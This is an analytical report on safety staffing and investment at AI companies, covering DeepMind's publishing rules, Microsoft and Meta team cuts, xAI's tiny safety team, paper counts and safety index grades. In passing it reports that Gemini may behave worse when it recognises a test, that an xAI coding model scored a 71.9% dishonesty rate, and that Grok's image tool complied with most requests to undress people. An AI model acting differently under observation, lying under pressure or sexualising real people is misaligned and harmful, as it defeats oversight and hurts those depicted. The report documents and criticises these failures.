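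The weak point is the size of the safety margin. Suppose the critical level is 100 points on some test, the alert threshold is 70, and models gain at most 25 points between rounds of testing. If a model scores 68 today, its successors can score at most 93 before the next round, so Google can release models in the meantime. If progress becomes twice as fast, a successor could score 118 before anyone tests it. Shah expects progress to stay smooth relative to the compute and labour that go into it, but accepts that it could become much faster in calendar time if AI systems take over the research. Google would then have to widen the margin or test more often.

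None of this explains why Google had to delay the results. If Google already had good evidence from Gemini 2.0, it could have published it on 25 March. It is also unclear when Google finished testing 2.5 Pro itself. The April model card listed the Frontier Safety Framework tests among activities "held prior to release", but the May version dropped that phrase.

### Safety reports for later models

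Google now seems to publish its reports more promptly. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of these reports, dates the Gemini 3 Pro card 18 November 2025, the day the model launched. For 2026, it lists 19 February for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 May for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 21 July for Gemini 3.6 Flash. These are the dates of the latest updates, so each card was public by then at the latest. The index doesn't give launch dates, so it can't show by itself that every 2026 card came out on the day of release.

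Google also published a separate Frontier Safety Framework report for Gemini 3 Pro. The level of detail in such reports depends partly on how much time a few people have. In the December 2025 interview, Shah mentioned an opening for an engineer to run the dangerous-capability tests and write the report. He did not think the report needed much more detail, but said that anyone who did could join the team and do the work. Google could easily afford a few more writers, so the detail is presumably limited by how much the company and the team think it matters.

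### Tighter rules on publishing research

In April 2025, a week after the Gemini 2.5 Pro release, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Its sources were seven current and former researchers, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI papers, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher could not imagine the company now releasing its 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots.

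An embargo on a better training method protects Google's lead and does little harm to safety research, and it may even slow competition between AI labs slightly. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relayed a more worrying claim, that DeepMind held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. A study of how a model fails is often a safety study, and people who use the model may need to know the result. DeepMind responded that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community.

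The safety team's published work since then gives that answer some support. The team has published unflattering results, including evidence that Gemini may behave worse when it recognises a test, and has reported that an interpretability method it had invested in heavily mostly failed to help with practical tasks. But outsiders see only the papers that passed review. Shah and Farquhar also say that most of the team's work on safeguards is unpublished, though secrecy is easier to justify there because details could help attackers.

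Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* reports that a former researcher told the Financial Times the company had come to care more about product and less about sharing results for the general good. This complaint about product pressure comes from scientists who wanted to do open research, and it does not show that safety teams lost staff or compute.

### Why so few safety researchers have left in protest

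Google's best-known conflict with its own AI researchers came almost two years before ChatGPT. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led an AI ethics team in Google's research division, which was then separate from DeepMind. Gebru left in December 2020 after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company, after she had searched her work messages for evidence of how it had treated Gebru. The dispute was about control over research and the treatment of staff, not a rushed launch. It resembles the publishing complaints of 2025 in that the paper criticised a technology Google was using.

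Public resignations from DeepMind's safety staff have been rare since 2023. The clearest case is Alex Turner, who left in June 2026 after more than two years on the safety team. Turner cited Google's April agreement to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, and said that months of internal advocacy had achieved nothing. Google had a commercial interest in the deal, but Turner's reported objection was to what a customer might do with the model, not to a shortage of resources or time for testing.

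Better resources may be part of the explanation. In a July 2026 recruitment post, Google DeepMind said the safety team had significant leadership support and substantial amounts of compute. The post is an advertisement and gives no figures, but former members have not publicly contradicted it the way OpenAI's researchers contradicted their company. DeepMind also never promised its team anything as specific as 20% of its compute. Shah says Google is "paranoid" about making commitments, which makes it less likely that anyone would leave over a broken one.

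Fear of breaking confidentiality probably explains less. More than 580 Google employees signed a letter against the Pentagon deal, and Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, publicly called its restrictions "meaningless weasel words", so people at Google are evidently willing to embarrass the company. But criticising a contract that has been in the news doesn't require revealing private information. Fear of breaking confidentiality could still silence a tester who wanted to say, for example, that a model had only three days of checks.

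In August 2026 the journalist Nolan interviewed current and former DeepMind staff about missed deadlines, burnout and lost independence. Neglect of safety teams was not among their main complaints, although engineers working on Gemini might not have known of any such neglect.

Recruitment may matter as much as any of these. The safety team tells applicants that it prefers "knowledge over advocacy" and wants people who like this approach. Shah thinks catastrophic misalignment is plausible but unlikely. A team that selects for this temperament will have fewer members who resign in alarm, whatever its budget. Members who do become unhappy can quietly move to another company. Dave Orr, one of the team's four leaders in 2024, now heads Safeguards at Anthropic. Orr was not necessarily unhappy, since DeepMind staff of all kinds have been leaving for companies whose shares were about to go on sale.

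DeepMind's safety team has probably had steadier support than Superalignment did, but nothing in the company's structure guarantees that support. As evidence that the company cares about safety, Shah says that concern about AGI was one of Demis Hassabis's reasons for founding DeepMind, and that it has long paid for a safety team it did not need to have. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over day-to-day control from Hassabis in August 2026 and reports directly to Pichai. Google says DeepMind will keep its separate leadership and research autonomy, but some of the engineers who spoke to Nolan expect the parent company to absorb more of DeepMind.

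## Safety teams at Meta, Microsoft and xAI

DeepMind's safety team grew at a company that could easily afford it. Microsoft and Meta could also afford safety teams, but both broke up teams that checked AI products for harm. Meta handed much of its product review to software. At xAI, which Musk founded in 2023, former staff say the safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

### Microsoft's ethics and society team

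Microsoft's ethics and society team helped designers and engineers apply the company's AI principles to products. At its largest, in 2020, it had about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A reorganisation in October 2022 cut it to about seven, and Microsoft laid them off on 6 March 2023 as part of 10,000 job cuts, as Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reported.

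The team worked on everyday harms from products rather than catastrophes. In 2022 it wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, a Microsoft tool built on OpenAI's image model. Testers had found that a prompt naming an artist and a medium could produce pictures almost indistinguishable from the artist's own. The team suggested blocking the names of living artists and setting up a marketplace for their work. Employees said Microsoft launched the tool in a few countries without doing either. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch in response to the memo.

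John Montgomery, a Microsoft vice president for AI, told a team that it was shrinking because of product pressure, which managers rarely do. Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting, held after the October reorganisation. He said the pressure from Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, was "very very high" to move OpenAI's newest models "into customers hands at a very high speed", so much of the team would move to other parts of the company. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he declined, saying "the pressures remain the same".

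Few other cases have evidence this direct. Montgomery explained the cut privately while he was carrying it out, rather than complaining about it after resigning. The recording shows that he thought Nadella's and Scott's demands required the cut, but not that either of them wanted the team to shrink.

He also made this decision before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, so Microsoft was not reacting to a rival's success with chatbots. It had early access to the best models and a chance to gain on Google, which was far ahead in search. When Microsoft relaunched Bing with AI, it told investors that each percentage point of search share taken from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. Assuming each of the last seven team members cost $300,000 a year, closing the team saved about a thousandth of that amount. The saving can't have mattered much, though a company cutting 10,000 jobs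 may close small teams without much thought. Fortune (2023) wrote that the layoff was easy to interpret as the removal of "bothersome friction". Team members told Platformer that they had generally tried to support product development.

Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules for AI, and Platformer counted three groups still working on AI risks. Microsoft said that over six years it had increased the number of people responsible for applying its principles, both in that office and in product teams. Montgomery had told the team that it was "evolving", with more of the work moving into product teams. OpenAI later made much the same argument for dispersing its own safety staff.

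Microsoft may have had more responsible AI staff in 2023 than in 2017 and still have lost a function it needed. One former employee said people would read the office's principles and not know how to apply them, and that the ethics and society team's job was to show them how. Microsoft also gave no headcount, so its staffing could have grown over the six years but fallen in the last one.

### Meta's Responsible AI team and product reviews

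Fortune (2022) reported that Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, which looked for ethical problems in its social media products, in September 2022, while its share price and profits were falling. Rivalry between AI labs is unlikely to have been the reason, since ChatGPT had not been released yet.

Meta formed its Responsible AI team in 2019 to look for problems with the company's AI, such as models trained on data that was not diverse enough, according to Startup Daily's *Not responsible*. It split up the team in November 2023. Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023), citing The Information, reported that most members moved to the generative AI team and others to AI infrastructure, as part of a plan to put more resources into generative AI. Meta said the staff would keep supporting responsible AI work across the company. Its spokesperson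 Jon Carvill said it would "continue to prioritize and invest in safe and responsible AI development", as quoted in TweakTown's *Meta dissolves its team focussing on responsible AI development*.

Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had called 2023 the "year of efficiency", so saving money may again have been a motive. But Meta was moving these people to a product it wanted to build faster, so product pressure is a more plausible motive than it was in 2022. Whether they kept working on safety depended on what their new managers asked them to do.

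Meta changed how it approves its products in 2025. Previously, human reviewers assessed nearly every new feature for risks to privacy, harm to minors and the spread of false information, and a product team could not launch a feature until they approved it. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) describes the new process, based on internal documents. A product team fills in a questionnaire, and in most cases an AI system immediately lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has done so. People review a project only in some cases, such as when it involves new risks or the product team asks them to.

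Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. It said it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. However, documents showed that it was also considering automating assessments of AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods.

The 90% figure is less alarming if most updates are trivial, because then it matters more which updates people still review. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 1,000 updates carry a serious risk and that human reviewers miss 20% of them, or 4. Now suppose Meta automates 900 of the reviews, including 5 of the serious cases, and the system misses 60% of those 5, or 3. With far fewer updates to read, the human reviewers miss only 10% of the other 15, or 1.5 on average. The total is 4.5, slightly more than before. If the automated reviews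 include 10 of the serious cases instead, the total rises to 7.

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, gave a reason to doubt that product teams would assess their own risks well. Meta judges these teams partly on how quickly they launch, and he said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, thought a company that wanted both speed and quality would need to use more AI in its reviews and have people check it.

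Allyn and Bond named competition from TikTok, OpenAI, Snap and others as one factor behind the change, along with a shift in Meta's politics after Donald Trump's election. Meta said its Irish headquarters would continue to make decisions about products and data for users in the European Union, where the law requires stricter policing of platforms. Meta faces many of the same rivals there, so if European users kept more human review than users elsewhere, the law would be a likely reason.

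In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation, according to The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025). Most of the jobs involved reviewing projects for privacy and integrity risks. Michel Protti, the chief privacy officer for products, told staff that automation had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". He wrote in a memo, quoted in Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*, that Meta therefore didn't "need as many roles in some areas as we once did". If he was right about accuracy, Meta could have cut these jobs without making its products less safe. To check this, outsiders would need to know how many serious problems human and automated review each missed.

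Meta's later changes were much broader. The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026) reported that in spring 2026 Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, and moved another 7,000 people. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had created an applied AI engineering organisation in March to help improve its models faster. Neither change is evidence that Meta was singling out safety.

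### Meta's work on catastrophic risk

Meta seems to have expanded its work on catastrophic risk while human review of its products shrank. On 8 April 2026, the day it unveiled its Muse Spark model, the company announced an updated safety framework in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological threats, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

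A Preparedness, Red Teaming and Alignment team at Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds Meta's most advanced models, wrote the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) with an AI security team. The report is dated 28 April, 20 days after the launch announcement. In July, the same teams produced the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). They found that the new model reached the "high risk" threshold before safeguards, though not for loss of control, and judged that the safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. Neither report gives the share of Meta's staff who work on dangerous-capability testing.

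A single count of Meta's "safety staff" could mislead in either direction because it combines product review with work on catastrophic risks. Someone who checks whether a feature exposes teenagers to strangers cannot easily take over tests for biological weapons, and a strong catastrophic-risk team does not protect those teenagers. The end of the Responsible AI team therefore doesn't support critics' claims that Meta neglects extreme risks, and Meta's new framework doesn't address complaints about its product reviews.

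In June 2026, Meta also hired staff from Virtue AI, a security startup that had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI, but let them go about three months later. Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone blamed clashing work styles and said the labs remained focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk, according to Gold (2026), *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*. "Work styles" could mean anything from personal friction to a dispute over launch dates, so the departures are weak evidence of product pressure.

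### How many people worked on safety at xAI

*Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, gives the best figure for the size of xAI's AI safety team. Two people familiar with the company said the team had two or three members for most of 2025, compared with dozens on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals. The team was supposed to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. Three people can write filters and run some automated tests, but they can't run thorough expert studies of biological and cyber risks for each new model while also monitoring how customers use the old ones.

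Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024 and rose to a leadership position, claims that the company resisted safety work. In a lawsuit, he alleges that his supervisor, co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected his proposals for safeguards and fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present to company leaders on safety. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

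In October 2026, Kim told a New York City Council hearing that his boss had called AI safety useless because AI would kill everyone anyway (Kang, 2026, *xAI Safety*). A SpaceX representative at the hearing said she did not know about Kim's dismissal, and the council's speaker later told reporters she believed the representative was lying. Kim wants damages and now runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, so he has a financial and professional interest in the dispute. A court could test his account against xAI's internal messages.

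Three senior xAI staff responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced in early December 2025 that they were leaving. Ba, who led research and safety, left in February 2026, as did another co-founder. Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, counted at least six other researchers who left within a few weeks, and by mid-March nine of the 11 co-founders other than Musk had gone, according to Fortune (2026). Most of these people did not work mainly on safety, and Ba thanked Musk in his farewell post. Some of those who left wanted to start companies. Musk said some of the departures were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution" (The Decoder, *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*).

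The safety complaints came from two former xAI employees, quoted anonymously in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026). One said that "safety is a dead org at xAI", that the company had let the safety team go, and that little review remained beyond basic filters for material such as child sexual abuse images. The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever" and that engineers put changes straight into the product, for a long time with no human review. Both said xAI was trying to catch up with its rivals.

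"Zero" is an exaggeration if there were filters. The organisation chart Musk published showed four product areas and no safety team, but it may have omitted support staff. Siddiqui and colleagues also reported that xAI was recruiting more safety staff early in 2026. This does not necessarily conflict with the other accounts, because a company can lose its safety team and advertise for a new one in the same month. The accounts and Kim's lawsuit together make it likely that xAI had very few people working on safety, although some of the anonymous sources may be the same people.

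### The Grok image scandal

After leaving his government post in May 2025, Musk spent much of his time at xAI trying to make its chatbot, Grok, more popular. He promoted a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to Grok. xAI released flirtatious AI companions and relaxed its rules on training with sexual material. One person who worked on Grok's image generator estimated that from the spring of 2025 it complied with about 90% of requests to undress someone in a picture.

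Safety staff at X, the social network Musk had merged with xAI, repeatedly warned managers that xAI's tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. They also struggled to find out which xAI team to contact. In December, xAI still gave anyone with an X account access to its image-editing tools. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that from 29 December to 8 January, Grok produced 3 million sexualised images, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

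Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors generated by Grok and that the chatbot refused illegal requests. X later blocked some edits of real people in places where the resulting images were illegal. Regulators in California, Britain and the European Union opened investigations.

The warnings came before the damage, so xAI's managers can't easily claim the risk was unforeseeable. Other large AI companies were also competing for users but had mostly kept strict limits on editing pictures of real people. The scandal does not seem to have hurt Grok's popularity. Its average daily downloads were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same period of December, according to figures Siddiqui and colleagues took from a market research firm. That increase would have given a company that measured success by usage little reason to be more careful.

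### What xAI's safety framework required

xAI had published rules that might have prevented some of this neglect. It promised to finish a draft safety framework within three months but took about six, according to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. AI Lab Watch, which tracks labs' safety practices, also complained that the final version had dropped test thresholds that were in the draft. xAI (2025) published that version on 20 August 2025 and covered malicious use and loss of control. One of its conditions for releasing a model was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether a model will state things it does not believe when someone pressures it to.

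About a week later xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, whose rate was 71.9%. xAI argued that the result was not a serious concern because the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and few people would use it as a general assistant. That could justify a separate limit for coding models, but xAI had not set one. A dishonest coding agent might also do more damage than a dishonest chatbot because it can act on a user's computer. Drew noted in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that a new California law would require large AI companies to follow their own policies.

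On 31 December 2025, xAI issued a new framework that used the California law's definition of catastrophic risk, and it updated the framework in June 2026. The current version describes risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control (xAI, 2026). In September, SpaceX said its newest model, Grok 4.7, had set records on two tests of how well models block malicious biology and hacking requests (Deutscher, 2026). This suggests safeguards against serious misuse had improved since 2025, though companies choose which test results to advertise.

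A published safety framework is a poor indicator of how many people a company has working on safety. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists Meta, Microsoft and xAI among 12 companies with published frameworks. xAI reportedly had two or three people on its safety team when it published its first.

### Whether a leader's concern predicts investment

Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade and presented xAI as a safer alternative to OpenAI. At his trial against OpenAI in 2026, he argued that preventing AI from "killing us all" meant keeping it away from people trying to profit from it, but acknowledged that xAI was for-profit. When OpenAI's lawyer asked about xAI's "safety card", an informal name for a system card, Musk replied, "Why would it be a card?" The lawyer suggested that Musk worried about safety mainly when someone else was in charge (Axios' *Musk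 casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*). Campbell, who criticised OpenAI at the same trial, thought xAI's approach was probably worse than OpenAI's.

Kim's lawsuit claims that Musk expected xAI to do proper safety testing and that Ba ignored his instructions to do it. One of Field's sources said that Musk wanted a "more unhinged" model because he regarded safety as censorship. He may have meant restrictions on what Grok could say, while still caring about AI that escapes human control. On either account, Musk, as xAI's chief executive, did not ensure that more than a few people were working on the dangers he warned about.

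A leader can also be very worried about catastrophe and spend little on safety work, because its value depends on how much of the risk it can remove. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% but thinks safety work can't reduce it, roughly the view Kim attributes to his boss, has no reason to fund any. If the chance is only 5% but safety work could halve it, the work would lower the risk by 2.5 percentage points. A worried leader may also put the money into catching up with rivals, in the belief that none of them would be as responsible, which is the reason Coxon heard at Anthropic.

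전 reported in *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고* (2026) that Zuckerberg has argued that developers, rather than outside regulators, should decide how fast to build AI. Yet Meta has a named team that tests for catastrophic risks, and it publishes the findings. Anthropic and DeepMind have both leaders who are concerned about safety and long-standing safety teams, so a leader's concern may help. But Musk's record makes concern a poor predictor by itself. It would be more useful to know whom a leader puts in charge of safety, how many people that person can hire, and whether anyone can delay a launch.

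### Falling investment and a low starting level

| Company and work | Earlier position | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, ethics and society | About 30 people in 2020 | About seven in October 2022, none from March 2023 |
| Meta, Responsible AI | Separate team from 2019 | Staff dispersed in November 2023 |
| Meta, product risk reviews | Almost all by people | Plan to automate up to 90%; more than 100 jobs cut |
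| Meta, catastrophic risk | First framework after the 2024 Seoul commitments | Stricter framework and detailed reports in 2026 |
| xAI, AI safety | Two or three people for most of 2025 | Senior departures, then new recruitment |

Microsoft's case is useful evidence about product pressure because the record includes the safety team's initial resources, a later reduction and a manager's explanation for it. Readers can weigh that explanation against other possible causes from the same period, such as the company-wide layoffs. At Meta, some safety work shrank and some apparently grew. Competition, cost-cutting and politics are all possible causes.

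xAI's low staffing in 2025 is strong evidence that the company gave safety little priority, but weaker evidence that competition reduced its investment. None of the former employees described a larger team that xAI had cut to two or three people. Musk may have wanted a small team whatever his rivals did. A steady headcount would not mean steady investment either, because the safety share falls as the rest of the company grows.

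Competition could still have kept xAI's safety team small, because xAI started years behind OpenAI and was under pressure from its first day. If so, xAI should have more room to hire safety staff once Grok catches up, but catching up should make little difference if the cause was Musk's own preferences. The recruitment in early 2026 can't settle this, because it followed a public scandal and came while regulators were investigating.

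## Measuring safety investment across the industry

The cases so far overrepresent closures and resignations, because reporters rarely write about a safety team when it grows. Figures that cover many companies over several years can partly correct for this. Researchers and campaigners have counted safety staff and safety papers and graded companies' practices, and some labs' financial accounts have become public. Most of the counts have risen since 2023, but none shows the share of each lab's resources that goes to safety each year, which would be the most useful figure for judging product pressure.

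### Amount and share

Suppose a lab grows from 500 people to 5,000 while its safety team grows from 50 to 150. The team has tripled, but its share of the staff has fallen from 10% to 3%. Only about 2% of the 4,500 people the lab added joined the safety team.

The absolute number of safety staff matters most for work that doesn't grow with the company. Finding out whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon takes about as many experts at a company of 5,000 as at a company of 500, so a larger safety team can do this better. The share of staff who work on safety is a better guide to priorities, because it reflects how managers divided the people they had. It also matters for work that grows with the business. If a lab goes from 50 safety staff and two model releases a year to 150 safety staff and ten releases, it goes from 25 safety staff per model to 15.

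A rising share can mislead too. A lab that cut its workforce from 5,000 to 2,000 and its safety team from 150 to 100 would raise its safety share from 3% to 5%, though it would have 50 fewer people working on safety.

### Counting researchers

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on an online forum, estimates that the whole field had about 400 full-time jobs in 2022, with 300 in technical research and 100 in other work such as governance and advocacy. It estimates that by 2025 there were about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in other work. One reader thought this was probably a significant underestimate because dozens of organisations were missing. The author had not come across the ones the reader listed and agreed to work on adding them.

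On these figures, the number of technical safety researchers grew by about 26% a year, far more slowly than headcount at OpenAI and Anthropic grew by Zeki Data's estimates. Safety researchers have probably become scarcer relative to the staff of the fastest-growing labs, even though their number doubled. This does not prove that the share of staff working on safety fell at either lab, since both could have hired a growing fraction of the field.

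In the most direct attempt to count safety staff inside labs, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) asked nine companies roughly how many full-time technical staff worked in each of their safety research teams. Five companies returned the survey, and only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving their sizes. Z.ai described its team's job as immediate product safety, such as stopping users from tricking a model into breaking its rules, so its answer may include few people doing longer-term research.

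The other public figures for single labs come from different people counting different jobs. Kokotajlo thought OpenAI had about 16 people left working on AGI safety in August 2024, while Kolter testified in May 2026 that about 200 people worked on safety there. These figures therefore don't show that OpenAI's safety staff grew twelvefold between those dates.

### Papers as a share of AI research

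The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks scientific publications, has the broadest count of safety papers. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* found about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022. The next edition, *Still a drop in the bucket*, found about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023. Annual output grew by 312% over that period, but safety still made up only about 2% of AI research because the rest of the field was growing too.

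The latest data run to 2024. In ETO's *AI safety*, the 11,829 articles with American authors make up 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles since 2019. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts research on AI in medicine at nearly 200,000 articles, or roughly 10% of all AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles. Safety would then make up just under 3% of AI research. This is a rough calculation from rounded figures, and ETO has improved its data and expanded its classification of research fields, so the apparent rise from 2% may not be real, though there is no sign of a fall.

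*How much of ML research is about AI safety* found much faster growth in a smaller set of papers, those accepted by three leading machine learning conferences. Based on titles and abstracts, a language model classified 2,328 of the papers from 2019 to 2026, or 4.2%, as safety research. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Most of the growth came from researchers outside the organisations and funders that specialise in safety. Those organisations and funders produced or funded 5 of the 9 safety papers in 2019, but only 150 of 954 in 2026.

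These shares are good evidence that safety has become a more popular research subject, but they don't reliably show what labs spend, because most of the papers come from universities and other institutions. The share would still rise if a lab closed its safety team in the same year that a thousand academics took up the subject.

### Papers by company

The Future of Life Institute also counted the labs' own papers. It included technical work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and research into models' internal workings, but excluded model cards and research on capabilities.

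| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All nine | 22 | 40 | 41 | 24 |

The total nearly doubled in 2024. It barely changed in 2025, but only because Anthropic published much more that year while the other companies' combined output fell from 29 papers to 21. Those companies then published 16 in the first five months of 2026, a pace of about 38 a year, so the drop does not seem to have lasted. It also may not have been real, because AI Lab Watch compiled the list up to July 2025 and the institute extended it from there, and they may disagree about what counts as a safety paper.

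An earlier count by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had similar problems. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, a corrected count after faulty code had left some papers out of the first version. When Stein-Perlman (2024), in *IAPS*, shared the study online, a reader, Arthur Conmy, checked the one field he knew well, DeepMind's research on the internal workings of models, and found that the data missed about half of it. An error that large could hide a real fall in output or create the appearance of one.

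The think tank's findings about subject matter may be more useful than its total. It found few or no papers on deliberately training flawed models to study them, the safety of many AI systems interacting, or designing systems to be safe from the start. It did not expect companies' incentives to work on these subjects to grow much. A lab could therefore publish more safety papers every year and still neglect the problems least useful to its products. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) points out that the study covered only work done before a model's release, so it left out research on what happens once people start using the model.

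Dividing a lab's safety papers by all its papers would come closer to measuring its safety share, but labs publish in different ways. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety* used a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 DeepMind papers. It cautions against comparing DeepMind with the other two, because adding a paper to an index is very different from putting a post on the front page of a company's website. DeepMind's figure is probably closer to how its researchers spend their time, while the other two partly reflect what the companies want visitors to see.

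Secrecy affects all these counts. DeepMind's safety leaders say most of their work on safeguards is unpublished, and a lab that moved researchers from writing papers to protecting its products would appear to be cutting back on safety.

### The AI Safety Index

Seven outside experts grade the companies for the Future of Life Institute's index. For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The experts graded each company in the areas they knew about and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the area grades.

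| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | July score (A = 4.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Four of the eight companies graded both times got a lower grade in July, and only Meta got a higher one. The lower grades don't necessarily show a decline across much of the industry, because the institute had changed the test. It added a reviewer, along with indicators for serious safety incidents and military use, both of which can lower a company's grade without any change in its safety staff or spending. The letter grades also make some of the changes look larger than they were. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and xAI missed a D- by 0.05.

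The grades for individual areas are weaker evidence that the leading labs got worse. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each a C+ for safety frameworks and a D for existential safety. By the following July, their grades were B-, C+ and C respectively for frameworks, and D+, D+ and D for existential safety. Three of the six grades rose and one fell.

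The three failing companies are American, Chinese and French. The grades of the Chinese developers are especially hard to interpret. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have no published safety framework, and according to the institute, their ratings largely reflect China's regulations rather than leadership of their own. Reviewers received a summary of those regulations so that they would not judge the companies purely by Western habits of disclosure. They also gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a little credit for having dedicated safety teams. DeepSeek did not return the survey, so it may have safety staff that the reviewers did not know about.

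The same problem affects every company to some extent. The institute relies mainly on public information, cannot check most of what companies tell it, and acknowledges that it has difficulty telling a secretive company from a careless one. The index is therefore a reasonable guide to companies' published practices but a weak measure of how much they invest in safety. A lab could improve its grade by publishing a whistleblowing policy, which costs very little, but could get no credit for spending another $100 million on unpublished safety research.

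Reviewers also found that none of the companies had run human uplift trials on the flagship models they assessed. These trials compare how well people do at a dangerous task with and without a model's help. A lack of time or money for testing could explain the absence, but a company might also have skipped the trials because its model did badly on easier tests.

The clearest decline in the index is in companies' safety commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause. Google's first Frontier Safety Framework said the company "would" put development or deployment on hold if its safeguards fell behind. The second said only that its response "may" involve doing so, and later versions contain no such commitment. For its most serious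 risk threshold, Meta replaced an instruction to stop with one to develop the model with mitigations. These changes weaken the rules that safety teams can appeal to when they want a delay, but they do not show how many people or chips the teams have.

### What the accounts show

Anthropic's preparations to sell shares gave outsiders a better look at its finances, but the published spending figures do not show precisely how much goes to safety. The cover of its *Form S-1* (2026) cites the company's commitment to AI safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reported that amount for the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion. The figure does not separate safety experiments from training new models or running models for customers. It is consistent with six-month safety spending of about $90 million, if safety received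 1% of the total, or about $900 million, if it received 10%.

Mowshowitz read the filing closely and listed ten main takeaways, which include compute commitments of roughly $800 billion but no amount for safety. He also noted that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. The company is therefore unlikely to lack money for safety research, though it could still lack chips or people with the skills to do it.

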